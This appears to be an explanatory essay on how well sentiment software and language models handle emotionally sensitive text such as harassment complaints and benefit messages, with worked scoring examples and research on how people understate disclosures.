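# Limits of AI on emotionally sensitive text: sentiment, harassment complaints and human escalation

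## Which texts and systems are meant

Employers and public bodies use software to score, sort, summarise and answer some of the writing people send them. Most of this writing is routine, but some is sensitive text, meaning a complaint, comment, case note or piece of feedback that could harm the writer or someone it describes if misread. Personnel departments, benefit offices and complaints bodies need to know how well software handles sensitive text and when it should pass a text to a person. The answers depend a good deal on the kind of text and the system.

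The most obvious texts are complaints, such as a grievance against a manager or a letter to an ombudsman. Complainants now sometimes get a chatbot to draft them. The texts also include open survey comments, which people write in the free-text box under the rating scales. People use that box to report danger, although it isn't designed for that. In Nextgov's *VA is already using AI to identify and assist veterans in crisis* (2024), officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs describe how they apply AI to such comments. Route Fifty's *AI-based ‘listening’ helps VA monitor vets’ mental health* (2020) reports that the department's survey programme had produced about 2,800 crisis alerts by November 2019, and that 70% of the feedback was complimentary.

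In case notes, by contrast, a professional writes about someone else, as when a social worker describes a child or an official describes an asylum seeker. The person a misreading would hurt may therefore never see the text. Performance feedback is usually a manager's or colleague's judgement of a worker, but workers can also use a feedback form to describe mistreatment.

An invented staff survey comment illustrates the terms: "The team is lovely. I would just rather not do the late close with Rob any more." Polarity is how positive or negative the wording is, and here it is mildly positive. Severity is how serious the events behind the text are, regardless of the wording. Here it is unknown, because Rob may be slow at cashing up, or he may have cornered the writer in the stockroom. If he cornered her, her second sentence is a disclosure, meaning a passage that tells the reader, directly or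 indirectly, of harassment, abuse, danger or serious distress. Escalation means passing a text or conversation from software to a person who can judge it and act. In this case, that person would ask her why she no longer wants to work the late close with Rob.

"Intent" here could mean the writer's or Rob's. The writer's intent is what she wants the reader to understand or do, perhaps to change the rota or notice that something is wrong. Rob's intent is what he meant. He may think he was joking, and an investigator who needs to know would have to ask him and the witnesses. A system that processes only her comment has some evidence about what she wants but almost none about what he meant.

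### The four jobs

Scoring attaches a number to a text, such as a polarity between −1 and +1 or a probability that the text is urgent. Classifying attaches a label from a list. Summarising produces a shorter text, and replying drafts or sends an answer. For the comment about Rob, a system could reasonably return a high satisfaction score, the label "rota", the summary "positive about team, requests shift change" and a reply with a link to the shift-swap form. Each output fits the comment's wording, but none would prompt anyone to ask about Rob.

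One mailbox can combine most of these jobs. The UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) receives about 30,540 emails a month at its correspondence address. FCDO's *Correspondence Triage*, a record from December 2025, describes the software that processes them. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from earlier that year, sorts each email by type and theme and classifies the sender's request, the overall sentiment, or both. The software also summarises emails and may suggest a standard response to repeat enquiries, but staff write and sign off the replies. FCDO puts the accuracy of the sorting by type at about 60%, up from 34% with the previous model, and staff can overwrite the result. The official list of *Algorithmic transparency records* also includes a Correspondence Drafter, which helps officials elsewhere in government write responses.

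Employers have started to use general-purpose models in investigations. In April 2025, Emily Knight and Daniel Gray, lawyers at Mishcon de Reya, wrote for SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, that such a model can condense an employee's grievance for the investigation report. Their condition was that a person checks the result and decides the outcome. The clearest example for case files is the Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool. The department intended to put it into live use in January 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026).

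Under the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) ethics and transparency policy* (2026) of the UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), AI may summarise complaints and find themes across them, but human caseworkers decide every complaint that has passed triage, the initial sorting. The policy leaves room for automated decisions at triage itself, with a right to human review. This division is reasonable if triage is easy, but triage may be the hardest step for an indirectly worded complaint, because no investigator has looked at it yet.

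### One message, from submission to decision

People who claim Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for those of working age, send their case managers about two million messages a month through an online journal. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) described what happens to these messages in *Urgent Journal Messages*, published in October 2025.

Suppose a claimant writes on a Tuesday night that the rent is due and there is no point carrying on. Software searches the message for a stored list of words and phrases. Each has a weight that developers derived from past messages, and a logistic regression converts the weighted sum into a probability that the message is urgent. In its standard form,

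$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

where each $x_i$ records whether a phrase occurs and each $w_i$ is its weight. If $p$ exceeds a threshold, the message turns red on the case manager's dashboard. The case manager reads it, removes the flag if it is wrong, and decides what to do. Messages without a flag wait their ordinary turn, but a case manager reads those too, and can add a flag by hand. So the software affects only the order in which people read. Order matters a great deal to someone in danger that night, and the manual flagging that the tool replaced took over 24 hours.

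None of this involves a large language model. DWP considered one and does not currently use it for this task.

### How a model turns text into a label or a summary

A language model is more flexible than a list of phrases. It splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and adjusts those numbers layer by layer according to the surrounding tokens. As a result, "close" has different numbers in "late close" than in "close friend". Developers set the model's weights beforehand by training it on very large amounts of text.

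DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a November 2025 record, describes a system that processes about 25,000 scanned letters and documents a day. It is built on BART, a 2019 model with about 406 million parameters. The software pairs a letter with a statement such as "this letter concerns domestic abuse", and the model computes the probability that the letter implies the statement. Letters that score above a threshold go on a daily list, and trained staff open the scans and judge for themselves. Before launch, the developers tested the model on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some public examples and two redacted real letters. DWP reports no failures on that test and subsequent daily manual checks, but it publishes no error rates, and such a small, mostly synthetic test shows little about how well the scanner handles guarded or indirect letters.

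With a newer model such as GPT-4.1, staff can write a prompt (an instruction) that lists the categories, and the model generates the name of one. The UK tax authority, HMRC, uses another method for part of its survey analysis. HMRC's *Organisational Listening Tool* described it in June 2026. Software turns each comment into numbers, groups comments whose numbers are close together, and has a language model name each group. This is a sensible way to learn what thousands of people are annoyed about, but a lone disclosure has no similar comments to be grouped with, so it may end up unclassified or inside a topic about something else.

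The model generates a summary one token at a time, selecting each according to its probability given the source text, the instruction and the tokens generated so far. This basic procedure does not check the finished summary against the source.

In every case the system works from the text it is given. It has no information about tone of voice, facial expressions, earlier complaints or who manages whom unless the organisation adds it. DWP acknowledges that judging journal messages without context may make some predictions inaccurate, but defends the choice because it limits how much sensitive information the tool processes. I think people underestimate how much information can also be lost before the model runs.

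HMRC deletes an entire comment if it contains what looks like a phone number, an address or a sum of money, so a comment that ends with "please ring me on" and a number is never analysed. At the Foreign Office, Microsoft's content filter can block an email as too offensive or sensitive for the model. The software then files the email as offensive, and staff can review it by hand. A frank account of sexual violence could plausibly be blocked and filed as offensive in this way.

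### Recall, precision and the base rate

A system's recall is the share of real disclosures that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged texts that are real disclosures. Its false-positive rate is the share of ordinary texts that it flags. The base rate is the share of texts in the channel that contain a disclosure.

For the journal tool, which looks for messages that indicate a risk of harm, DWP reports a recall of 79.7% and a precision of 15.3% during 2024. According to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025), this means the tool catches about four in five of the messages it should, and about 15 of every 100 flags are right. The precision is low mostly because urgent messages are rare. DWP developed the model on 53,635 urgent messages and a random sample of 5,354,268 others, or roughly one urgent message in a hundred. If the live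 channel has the same base rate, 100,000 messages would include 1,000 urgent ones, of which the tool would flag 797 and miss 203. It would also flag about 4,400 of the 99,000 ordinary messages. That is a false-positive rate of only 4.5%, but false alarms would still outnumber true ones by more than five to one.

There is more reason to doubt the recall figure. The staff who labelled the development data flagged only messages that contained certain key words, so an urgent message without those words could count as non-urgent. If the 2024 figure is based on similar labels, it measures how well the tool finds the kind of message people were already finding, and recall for indirect disclosures could be much lower.

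A workplace experiment produced the opposite pattern. Akben and Satko (2025), in *Advancing Harmful Content Detection in Organizational Research*, inserted microaggressions, slights that demean someone without open abuse, into 500 of 1,000 workplace emails. A large language model with a simple prompt reached a precision of 98% and a recall of 50%, meaning it was almost always right when it flagged an email but missed half of those with microaggressions. Microaggressions are far rarer in an ordinary inbox than in this sample. If only 1% of emails contained one, precision would fall to about a third at the same recall and false-positive rate.

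### How many organisations use such tools

Many figures exist on AI in personnel work generally, but few cover its use on sensitive text. SHRM surveyed HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* and found that 39% had AI in their HR function, rising to 60% in organisations with at least 5,000 employees. Recruiting was the most common use, at 27%. Labour and employee relations, which usually handles grievances, was among the areas with the least adoption. The headline results include no separate share for complaints or performance feedback. They are also unweighted, and SHRM gives the sample size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another, so the percentages are best treated as rough.

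Figures for "algorithmic management" are much larger. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers for the OECD and found at least one such tool in 90% of US firms, an average of 79% of firms across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% of firms in Japan. Their definition includes scheduling software and tools that only collect data on workers, and many of these tools involve no AI. Desmarais (2025) reported in Euronews that a study for the European Commission found algorithms or AI automating decisions traditionally made by managers in a quarter of workplaces. The closest item to sensitive text in the OECD survey is software that monitors the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails. TUAC, the trade union committee that advises the OECD, reports in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that 55% of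 US firms monitor workers' communications, compared with 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan.

Some systems used by public bodies are documented, but there is no comparable percentage for them. UK central government publishes records of tools that deal directly with citizens or significantly influence decisions about them, which is why so many of the examples here are British. The records show that such software handles millions of messages a year. Computer Weekly also reports a correspondence triage tool at the Treasury. The government records cannot show how common such tools are in local councils or in other countries.

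### Why organisations want them

The strongest argument for using software is volume. HMRC states that its staff cannot read and digest 30,000 free-text comments a week. Without software, most of those comments would realistically go unread, so even a tool that misses things can help. The UK transport department's tool for consultation responses, working without any human oversight, found around 75% of the themes that human analysts had identified, according to Highways Magazine's *DfT eyes annual savings AI consultation analysis tool*. The argument is stronger where software adds to existing work, as with DWP's letter scanner, which replaced no existing service. It is weaker where an organisation cuts human reading because it has a scanner. In investigations, a single complaint can also bring in thousands of emails and documents, as SHRM Labs' *The Human Oversight Imperative* notes, although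 that 2026 article relies heavily on the chief executive of a company that sells software for the purpose.

Speed matters most when a message is urgent, and the journal tool was clearly faster than a process that took more than a day. Consistency is harder to assess, because a fixed scoring rule gives the same text the same score every time, which tired people do not, but it also repeats its mistakes. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers who used algorithmic tools said their own decisions had improved, but the survey recorded only their perceptions. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

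Some people may also find it easier to tell a machine what happened than to tell a manager, particularly when the complaint is about that manager or the manager's friend. This possibility is part of the case for AI-led interviews about harassment. SHRM Labs, by contrast, holds that witnesses need to feel heard by another person. Both could be true of different people, but making a disclosure easier to write does little good if the software then misclassifies it as a comment about the rota.

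## How people write about harassment and distress

People who write about harassment or distress often choose words that give little away. The following complaint is invented:

> "I'm sure he doesn't mean anything by it. He's started walking me to my car after late shifts. I've asked to move to mornings, it's better for me anyway. The new rota is confusing and I'd appreciate some clarity."

The writer's only explicit request is for a clearer rota. She never uses the word "harassment" or names the man, and she excuses him before describing anything he did. She may have nothing to report, but people who do often write much like this, and psychologists have studied some of the reasons.

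### Behaviour without the label

A survey can ask people directly whether anyone has sexually harassed them at work, or it can list specific acts and ask which ones they have experienced. The two methods give very different results. *Reported Incidence Rates of Work-Related Sexual Harassment in the United States* (Ilies, Hauserman and colleagues, 2003) combined 55 samples with more than 86,000 respondents. On average, 58% of women reported experiencing potentially harassing behaviour, but only 24% reported experiencing sexual harassment.

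"Potentially harassing" is a wide category, so the difference doesn't show how many women were harassed without knowing it. Researchers have long argued about what the gap means. Some think people withhold the label because the behaviour was too minor to deserve it. Others think people don't want to be seen as victims, or don't know how much the term covers.

The same thing happens with rape, so minor behaviour can't be the whole explanation. Wilson and Miller (2016), in *Meta-Analysis of the Prevalence of Unacknowledged Rape*, pooled 28 studies of 5,917 women whose experiences met the researchers' definitions of rape. On average, 60.4% of the women did not call it rape. Women in this position often call it "bad sex" or a "miscommunication" instead. Some studies used broad definitions that included other unwanted sexual contact, but the figure was still 56.3% in samples with a narrower definition.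 Results from individual studies ranged from 27.6% to 88.2%, and most samples were of students, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

Interviews give a better idea of how people decide whether to call something sexual harassment. For *Workplace sexual harassment* (2024), Nielsen, Skov and colleagues interviewed 13 people in Denmark who had experienced it. The interviewees mostly reserved the term for touching, coercion and deliberate harm. One woman hesitated to use it for a colleague's explicit physical and verbal advances because he might not have realised that she didn't want them. Some interviewees needed years to make sense of what had happened. The interviews show that someone can describe an act accurately without using the word that a keyword search would look for, but the sample is too small and too dependent on the researchers' own networks to show how common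 such reasoning is.

Sexual harassment is a legal concept as well as an experience (Cortina and Areguin, 2021), so a person who writes the term may feel that she is making a formal accusation. *Calling it out?* (Lazard, Capdevila and Turner, 2023) describes an upsurge of women labelling past experiences as sexual harassment after prominent men were publicly condemned in 2017, so the gap that Ilies and colleagues measured may be narrower today.

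People sometimes say they were bullied or harassed but report few of the behaviours on a checklist. In *Gender Matters*, a study of workplace bullying, almost a quarter of the women who called themselves bullied reported too few bullying behaviours to reach the lower cut-off. They may still be right, since a checklist can omit what happened to them, but whether someone uses the label is not conclusive either way. The gap between the two measures also varies. *Socioeconomic Determinants of Bullying in the Workplace* cites Japanese figures of 5.9% by label and 9.0% by behaviour, a much smaller gap than the American one for sexual harassment.

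### Minimising and apologising

One of the Danish interviewees believed at first that her colleague meant well, that he was in love with her, and that he would stop once she set some boundaries. Another was sometimes offended by a colleague's sexual jokes but described him as "the kindest man in the world". Several wanted to be sure they hadn't misunderstood before they thought badly of a colleague.

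Victims may also minimise what happened to them as a way of coping. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* reports interviews with people who had made or shared faked sexual images and with people who appeared in them. One victim called what had happened to her a very stupid joke that went too far. Perpetrators also played down the harm, to justify themselves. The researchers suggest that victims may do it to reduce stress and keep some control. "It was only a joke" can therefore appear in both a complaint and the accused person's reply, and it isn't good evidence in either of how serious the events were.

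People can minimise an event and still be upset by it. A respondent in *Fear, "Discomfort," Anger, and Shame in the Night-Time Economy* wrote that men touched her without permission on most nights out. She felt disgusted and angry at the time, but afterwards was "not too bothered" because, as harassment went, it wasn't too bad. A medical student in *Influence of a sexism and sexual harassment prevention course* mentioned a hand "a little bit out of place" and added that it was "nothing more". Both women seem to compare what happened to them with what they think happens to everyone, or with something worse. A sentiment formula reduces such an account to one number, and a reader who takes "not too bad" as a severity rating doesn't know what the writer is comparing the event with.

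Apologies have a related source in self-blame. In *Omnipresence, Victim-Shaming and Non-Action*, a study of young people's views on harassment, a woman who was asked what she would tell a victim kept returning to the phrase "not your fault". The researchers read the repetition as a sign of how persistent self-blame is. The blame often comes from other people. In *An Exploratory Investigation Into Women's Experience of Sexual Harassment in the Workplace*, a woman describes how a customer pulled her over the counter and kissed her. When she told her boss, who turned out to be the customer's friend, he kept suggesting that she must have encouraged the customer. One of the Danish interviewees raised a colleague's behaviour with her co-workers, who told her to relax, and she began to doubt her own judgement. Someone who expects this kind of answer has good reason to open with "sorry, I'm probably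 overreacting". The apology may reflect how she thinks the reader will respond rather than how small the problem is.

### Flat and fragmented accounts

Many people expect a traumatised person's account to be disjointed. One theory is that a person who dissociates, or feels detached from what is happening, during an event may store the memory badly and later be unable to tell it in order. *Narrative fragmentation in child sexual abuse* (2018) sets out this theory and describes the evidence from adults as mixed. Several studies have linked disorganised memories to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and one from 1995 found that patients' accounts became more organised as their symptoms eased.

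O'Kearney and Perrott, in *Trauma narratives in posttraumatic stress disorder*, reviewed 19 studies and judged the evidence that these narratives are fragmented to be inconclusive. They found better support for a disturbed sense of time and for references to sights, sounds and other sensations. They also criticised the measures, many of which confused what a person said with how they put the sentences together.

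Word counts haven't produced a dependable marker either. *The relationship between language features and PTSD symptoms* (2025), a meta-analysis from a Shanghai hospital, combined 12 studies that compared people's vocabulary with their symptoms. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no association:

| Feature of the account | Association with PTSD symptoms |
|---|---|
| Words about death | 1.32 |
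| Negative emotion words | 1.21 |
| Length in words | 1.20 |
| Anger words | 1.14 |
| Anxiety words, positive emotion words, "I" and "me" | No clear association |

The associations in the first four rows are too small to justify the researchers' description of these features as reliable indicators for rapid screening. One study supplied 5,048 of the 5,706 participants, and some of the other studies found associations in opposite directions. In one, people with more severe symptoms used fewer words about death.

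The lack of an association with anxiety words is the most important finding for sensitive text. A complaint with no frightened language may still come from someone with severe symptoms, so a flat tone doesn't justify giving it lower priority. It would also be a mistake to treat flat or disordered writing as a sign of trauma, because tired people and poor writers produce it too. The participants in these studies had also agreed to tell their story, in an interview or a writing exercise, whereas someone who writes to her employer decides how much to tell and may stop after two sentences.

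### Fear of retaliation

Several of the Danish interviewees had rejected advances from a supervisor or colleague and then faced open hostility, rumours or a refusal to cooperate. Some found this harder to bear than the harassment. Yet they hesitated to call it retaliation, partly because the later behaviour wasn't sexual and so seemed unrelated. An employee in that position might write that a colleague has become difficult to work with but not mention the advance she refused, so a reader would see an ordinary personality clash.

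Others keep quiet on purpose. *Navigating the unspoken* (Palmieri, Pilgaard and Agardh, 2026) analysed ten discussions with 40 staff at Lund University in Sweden, recorded in 2019. Participants described silence as a way to protect careers and working relationships, and regarded senior researchers who brought in grants as "untouchable". They also described small protective acts, such as staying behind with a vulnerable colleague after a meeting or quietly moving a collaboration elsewhere. These acts leave very little in writing, at most perhaps a request to a manager to change a project team. The participants had volunteered, so they may have cared about the subject more than most of their colleagues.

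The pressure is greater where people can easily lose their jobs. *Coping strategies and perceived barriers of women hospitality workplace employees*, a study from Bahir Dar in Ethiopia, found that many workers feared revenge or dismissal and saw putting up with harassment as a skill the job required. Ilies and colleagues found that harassment was more common in organisations with large differences in power between levels. If employees there also have the most to fear, the most guarded messages may come from the workplaces with the most harassment.

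The woman who wrote about the car park doesn't know who will open her message. A reader can't tell whether the man who walks her to her car also draws up the rota.

### The serious matter beside a routine request

People may also mention a serious matter alongside a routine one, as when an email about annual leave ends with "one other thing". There seems to be little direct research on where in a message people disclose such matters, and the nearest evidence comes from other settings. Wilson and Miller warn that a patient may seek help for a problem caused partly by a rape that she doesn't call rape, and that the clinician may never find out about it. A checklist that uses the word "rape" won't help, because she won't tick that box.

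In one of the Danish interviews, a woman says that men at her workplace often groped women who went into the back room to fetch things. The younger women began asking her to fetch things for them, and she gradually worked out why. A request like this lets the person making it avoid the danger without accusing anyone. But it works only as long as someone agrees to it, and whoever does may never learn the reason for it.

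The invented complaint reverses the order, with the walks to the car early and the rota last, as the one point that calls for an answer. A busy manager could send her a clearer rota and believe he had dealt with the message. A literal summary would make that mistake easier because it keeps the stated requests and loses what they imply.

### What an experienced reader would ask

An experienced reader would first separate what the writer says from what her complaint suggests. She says that a man has started walking her to her car after late shifts, that she has asked to work mornings, and that the rota confuses her. She doesn't say that she dislikes the walks or that they are why she asked for mornings. But "started" means something changed, she defends the man against a suspicion nobody has raised, and "it's better for me anyway" sounds as if she has left out another reason.

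All of this could have an innocent explanation. The employer may have told staff not to cross the car park alone at night. The man may be a security guard, or a considerate colleague who parks next to her. She may want mornings because of a child's school hours, and the rota may just be bad. The complaint doesn't prove harassment, and a system or manager that recorded it as an allegation could harm a man who has done nothing wrong. But it does justify a conversation, which takes little effort.

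The most urgent thing to find out is whether she is due to work late tonight and how she feels about it. After that, a reader would want to know:

- who the man is, and whether he has any say over her shifts or her job
- how the walks began, and whether she has ever told him she would rather go alone
- what he says and does on the way, and what happens when they reach the car
- what made her ask for mornings, and whether anyone has answered
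- whether he does the same with other colleagues
- what she would like to happen next

These questions are about acts and let her choose the label, as Wilson and Miller recommend for screening. Someone who thinks harassment means touching may answer no to "Is he harassing you?" Bifulco (2021) describes similar techniques in research interviews about childhood trauma, where interviewers take people through events in order, keep to facts, and probe for detail and inconsistencies. The interviewer needs some restraint, though, because a worried employee who hears the same suspicion in six different questions may start to agree with it.

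### Complaints drafted with AI

If a chatbot drafted a complaint, a reader can't be sure that the wording shows how the complainant chose to describe events. Rachel Reddick, an attorney who investigates workplace complaints, wrote for SHRM in April 2026 about a long, tightly organised complaint full of legal terms. When she met the complainant, the account was unfocused, key details were unclear, and the complainant withdrew some of the allegations. She reports that investigators increasingly see phrases such as "retaliatory animus" from people who struggle to explain them. Some complainants may deny that an event in their own complaint took place, in which case the chatbot may have made it up.

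Reddick is one investigator describing her own experience, and she gives no figures. An interview may also be disjointed because the complainant is nervous, finds the events hard to put in order, or backs away because the person accused is still their manager. Reddick doesn't treat the mismatch as a reason for disbelief. She separates the framing (the labels and legal terms) from the allegation (what the complainant claims happened) and the evidence for it, and notes that AI can polish the framing without improving the rest. She also advises investigators to ask about writing aids neutrally, since many people use them.

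Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, measured how much language models change what people write. In their first experiment, 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write unaided and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o mini, which they could use as they liked. About half of the second group used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled the unaided ones. Among heavy users, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the unaided group, and pronouns were about half as frequent. Heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else was with theirs.

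The 68.9% is a relative increase, and the experiment doesn't isolate its cause, because participants were randomly assigned access to the model but chose how much to use it. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them.

The second experiment avoids this problem. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any type of word by less than 5%. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased positive words by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%. Even when asked for minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31–56%. One student had concluded that "perhaps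 America is not ready" for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, removed the "perhaps" and added a condition about introducing the cars efficiently.

A third part of the study compared about 18,000 peer reviews for an AI conference. Reviews that a detector classed as AI-written commented less often on clarity and gave higher scores. The abstract gives the difference in scores as a full point, but the averages in the results are 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of 0.3.

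None of these texts was a complaint, and the models that wrote and edited them were the smaller, cheaper ones in their families. A current model's effect on a harassment complaint could be smaller or larger. Still, the kinds of change Abdulhai and colleagues found would matter a great deal in a complaint, because pronouns show who did what to whom and words like "perhaps" show how sure the writer is. Asked to make the invented complaint more professional, a chatbot might produce "I wish to report a pattern of unwelcome conduct that has forced me to change my working hours", although the writer never called the conduct unwelcome or said that anything had forced her. It might also produce "I would like to request morning shifts and clarification of the new rota", which doesn't mention the man.

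Neither version would help a reader decide whether he did anything wrong. The law firm Gowling WLG warns that AI-drafted complaints can be "overly polished or even misleading", but polish alone is weak grounds for suspicion. Someone who writes in a second language, or who fears that she will sound hysterical, has good reason to ask for help with the wording. Some people do invent complaints. *Assessing Police Classifications of Sexual Assault Reports* (2016) combined seven studies and estimated that 5.2% of sexual assault reports were confirmed to be false. That figure covers reports to the police, and the remaining reports weren't necessarily true. It also doesn't show whether false complaints are better written than true ones.

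Gowling WLG also reports a suggestion that employers offer templates or checklists to help staff set out their concerns. Because people answer questions about labels and questions about acts so differently, a useful template would ask what the other person did, when, and who else was there before using the word "harassment".

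## How sentiment scores are made and what they miss

Sentiment software would turn the complaint about the car park into a number or a label such as "positive". It commonly uses one of three methods. A word-list method adds up values that people have assigned to individual words, a trained classifier learns from texts that people have labelled, and a prompted language model follows a written instruction. All three can estimate polarity reasonably well, but none measures severity unless someone designs it to.

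### Word lists

VADER is a free sentiment tool made for social media. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built it by collecting over 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons and having ten people rate each one from −4 to +4 without context. They dropped those whose ratings averaged zero or on which raters disagreed too much, leaving about 7,500. "Okay" has a value of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1, "sucks" −1.5 and "horrible" −2.5.

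The software adds up the values in a text after adjusting them by a few rules. An exclamation mark strengthens the total by about 0.29, and capitals strengthen a word by about 0.73. Words like "extremely" also strengthen the word they modify. If a sentence contains "but", the software halves the values before it and increases those after it by half. It also checks the three words before each rated word for a negation. In the version distributed with NLTK, a widely used language toolkit, a negation multiplies the word's value by −0.74. The code then converts the adjusted sum, $x$, into a score between −1 and +1:

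$$\text{score} = \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2 + 15}}$$

"It was good" therefore scores 1.9/√(3.61 + 15), or 0.44.

Hutto and Gilbert's paper gives values for only a few words, and none of them occurs in the car park complaint, so calculating its score by hand requires assumed values. If "better" and "appreciate" have the same value as "good" (1.9), "confusing" has the same value as "sucks" (−1.5), and every other word is neutral, then $x$ is 1.9 + 1.9 − 1.5 = 2.3 and the complaint scores 0.51. The real values will differ somewhat, but if only these three words count, the score stays positive unless "confusing" outweighs the two positive words combined. The sentence about the man walking her to her car adds nothing to the score, although it is the main reason to talk to her.

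Whether 0.44 or 0.51 counts as positive depends on the cut-offs. Hutto and Gilbert call anything above 0.05 positive and anything below −0.05 negative. The vaderSentiment documentation page *About the Scoring* gives 0.5 and −0.5 as typical cut-offs. "It was good", which scores 0.44, is positive by the first rule and neutral by the second, so two departments could report quite different results from the same comments.

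The rules also work badly on the minimising language that people often use in disclosures. The scores below use the published word values and treat all other words as neutral.

| Invented sentence | Adjusted sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| It was good. | 1.90 | 0.44 |
| It wasn't horrible. | 1.85 | 0.43 |
| The team is great, but Friday was horrible. | −2.20 | −0.49 |
| Friday was horrible, but the team is great. | 3.40 | 0.66 |
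| Great, another late shift with Rob. | 3.10 | 0.62 |

"It wasn't horrible" scores almost the same as "It was good", though few readers would take them to mean the same thing. A message that mentions a horrible Friday and then softens it with a compliment gets a clearly positive score, but the score would be negative if the compliment came first.

The last sentence is probably sarcastic, but the formula can't account for that. NLTK's code does include a short list of fixed phrases, among them "yeah right" at −2, so it can catch sarcastic phrases that someone listed in advance. The same list gives "the bomb" +3, because in American slang it is a compliment. The phrase could get the same value when an employee writes that she hasn't slept since the bomb. Dialect poses the same basic problem, because a list gives a word or phrase one value no matter who uses it.

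Despite all this, VADER did very well in its original test. On more than 4,000 tweets it reached an F1 of 0.96, against 0.84 for individual human raters. F1 combines precision and recall in one figure:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The comparison is slightly unfair to the humans because the correct answer was the average of 20 raters, and any one person will sometimes differ from that average. But it is good evidence that a simple formula can estimate how positive a tweet sounds. That may be enough for an organisation that wants to know whether people like the new canteen.

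### Reading polarity as severity

The serious error is to treat the most negative text as the most urgent one. Consider two more invented comments:

> "My manager put his hand up my skirt in the stockroom on Thursday. The rest of the week was good."

> "The parking is HORRIBLE and the new barrier sucks!"

In the first comment, "good" is the only word with an obvious value, so the score is 0.44. In the second, the capitals lower "horrible" to about −3.23, "sucks" adds −1.5, and the exclamation mark brings the sum to about −5.02, which gives a score of −0.79. If a personnel department sorts its comments from most negative to most positive, someone will read the second comment, about the barrier, before the first.

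A language model would probably recognise that the first comment describes an assault and might well label it negative. But if it is asked only how negative the wording is, it could still reasonably give the parking complaint a lower score, because the writer of the first comment reports the event in 13 plain words and then says something nice about her week. Better sentiment analysis will not reliably fix the order of the queue, because the department is wrong to sort comments by how negative they sound.

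Adding more emotional dimensions helps only somewhat. The 2025 version of the list in Mohammad's *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon* rates over 55,000 English terms for valence (how pleasant the term is), arousal (how agitated or active) and dominance (how much control it implies). These ratings could separate an angry text from a sad or helpless one, but a furious complaint about parking would still score higher on arousal than a flat account of an assault.

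Word lists catch some disclosures. In Apache's copy of AFINN, an older list, "afraid" and "alone" each score −2. A writer who says she is afraid to be alone with a colleague would get a strongly negative score, but the woman who asks to move to mornings would not, although both may be describing the same situation.

### What an average hides

Organisations rarely look at one sentence at a time. Suppose an employee's email has nine sentences that each contain the word "good" and one that contains "horrible". The nine score 0.44 each and the tenth scores −0.54. The average is 0.34, so the employee appears fairly contented. If the software treats the email as a single text, the word ratings add up to 14.6 and the score rises to 0.97, because the formula moves the scores of long, mostly positive texts towards +1.

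The effect is larger for a team. If 39 people write "It was good" and one writes "It was horrible", the team's average falls from 0.44 to 0.42. A manager looking at a quarterly chart wouldn't notice the change, or would attribute it to chance. If the fortieth person had written the comment about the stockroom instead, the average wouldn't have changed.

A dashboard could show the lowest-scoring sentence as well as the average score. This would be easy to add and would make "horrible" visible. It would help less with the stockroom comment, where the sentence about the assault scores zero, or with the car park complaint, where the lowest-scoring sentence is about the rota.

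### Trained classifiers and prompted models

A trained classifier can learn that certain combinations of words matter, but its scores depend on the labels in its training data and how common each one was. A prompted language model needs no new training, but its results depend on how staff word the instruction and whether they include examples.

Udayagiri, Chouhan and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an LLM*, compared these two methods and then combined them. They work for Five9, which supplies software to contact centres, but they tested the methods on public research data. IEMOCAP contains acted dialogue labelled with six emotions. MELD uses dialogue from a scripted television series and has seven emotion labels. CMU-MOSI contains unscripted video blogs labelled positive, neutral or negative.

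The fast classifier converts each turn of speech into 384 numbers, adds the average of the five turns before it, and records whether the speaker has changed. Several sets of decision trees each estimate the probability of every emotion, and a logistic regression combines their estimates. The whole process takes less than a hundredth of a second. The language model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

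In the combined system, the lightweight classifier labels every turn. If the probability of its top label is above a threshold, the system keeps that label. Otherwise, it sends the turn to the language model. Udayagiri and colleagues call this escalation, but no person is involved.

| Test data | Turns | Cheap classifier, F1 | Language model with its best prompt, F1 | Combined, F1 | Calibration error of classifier |
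|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 1,622 | 0.595 | 0.536 | 0.620 | 0.038 |
| MELD | 2,610 | 0.561 | 0.631 | 0.643 | 0.025 |
| CMU-MOSI | 686 | 0.725 | 0.814 | 0.824 | 0.046 |

The F1 figures are averages across the emotions, weighted by how often each occurs. The combination scored highest on all three datasets, at an estimated $61–85 per million turns against $99–170 for the language model alone. On CMU-MOSI, its lead over the language model was small enough that it could be due to chance. The researchers chose each threshold using the test answers, which slightly inflates the results. In simulations, choosing a threshold from 200 labelled turns instead typically lowered F1 by less than one point. When they replaced the cheap classifier with a stronger one, the advantage on IEMOCAP was no longer statistically significant.

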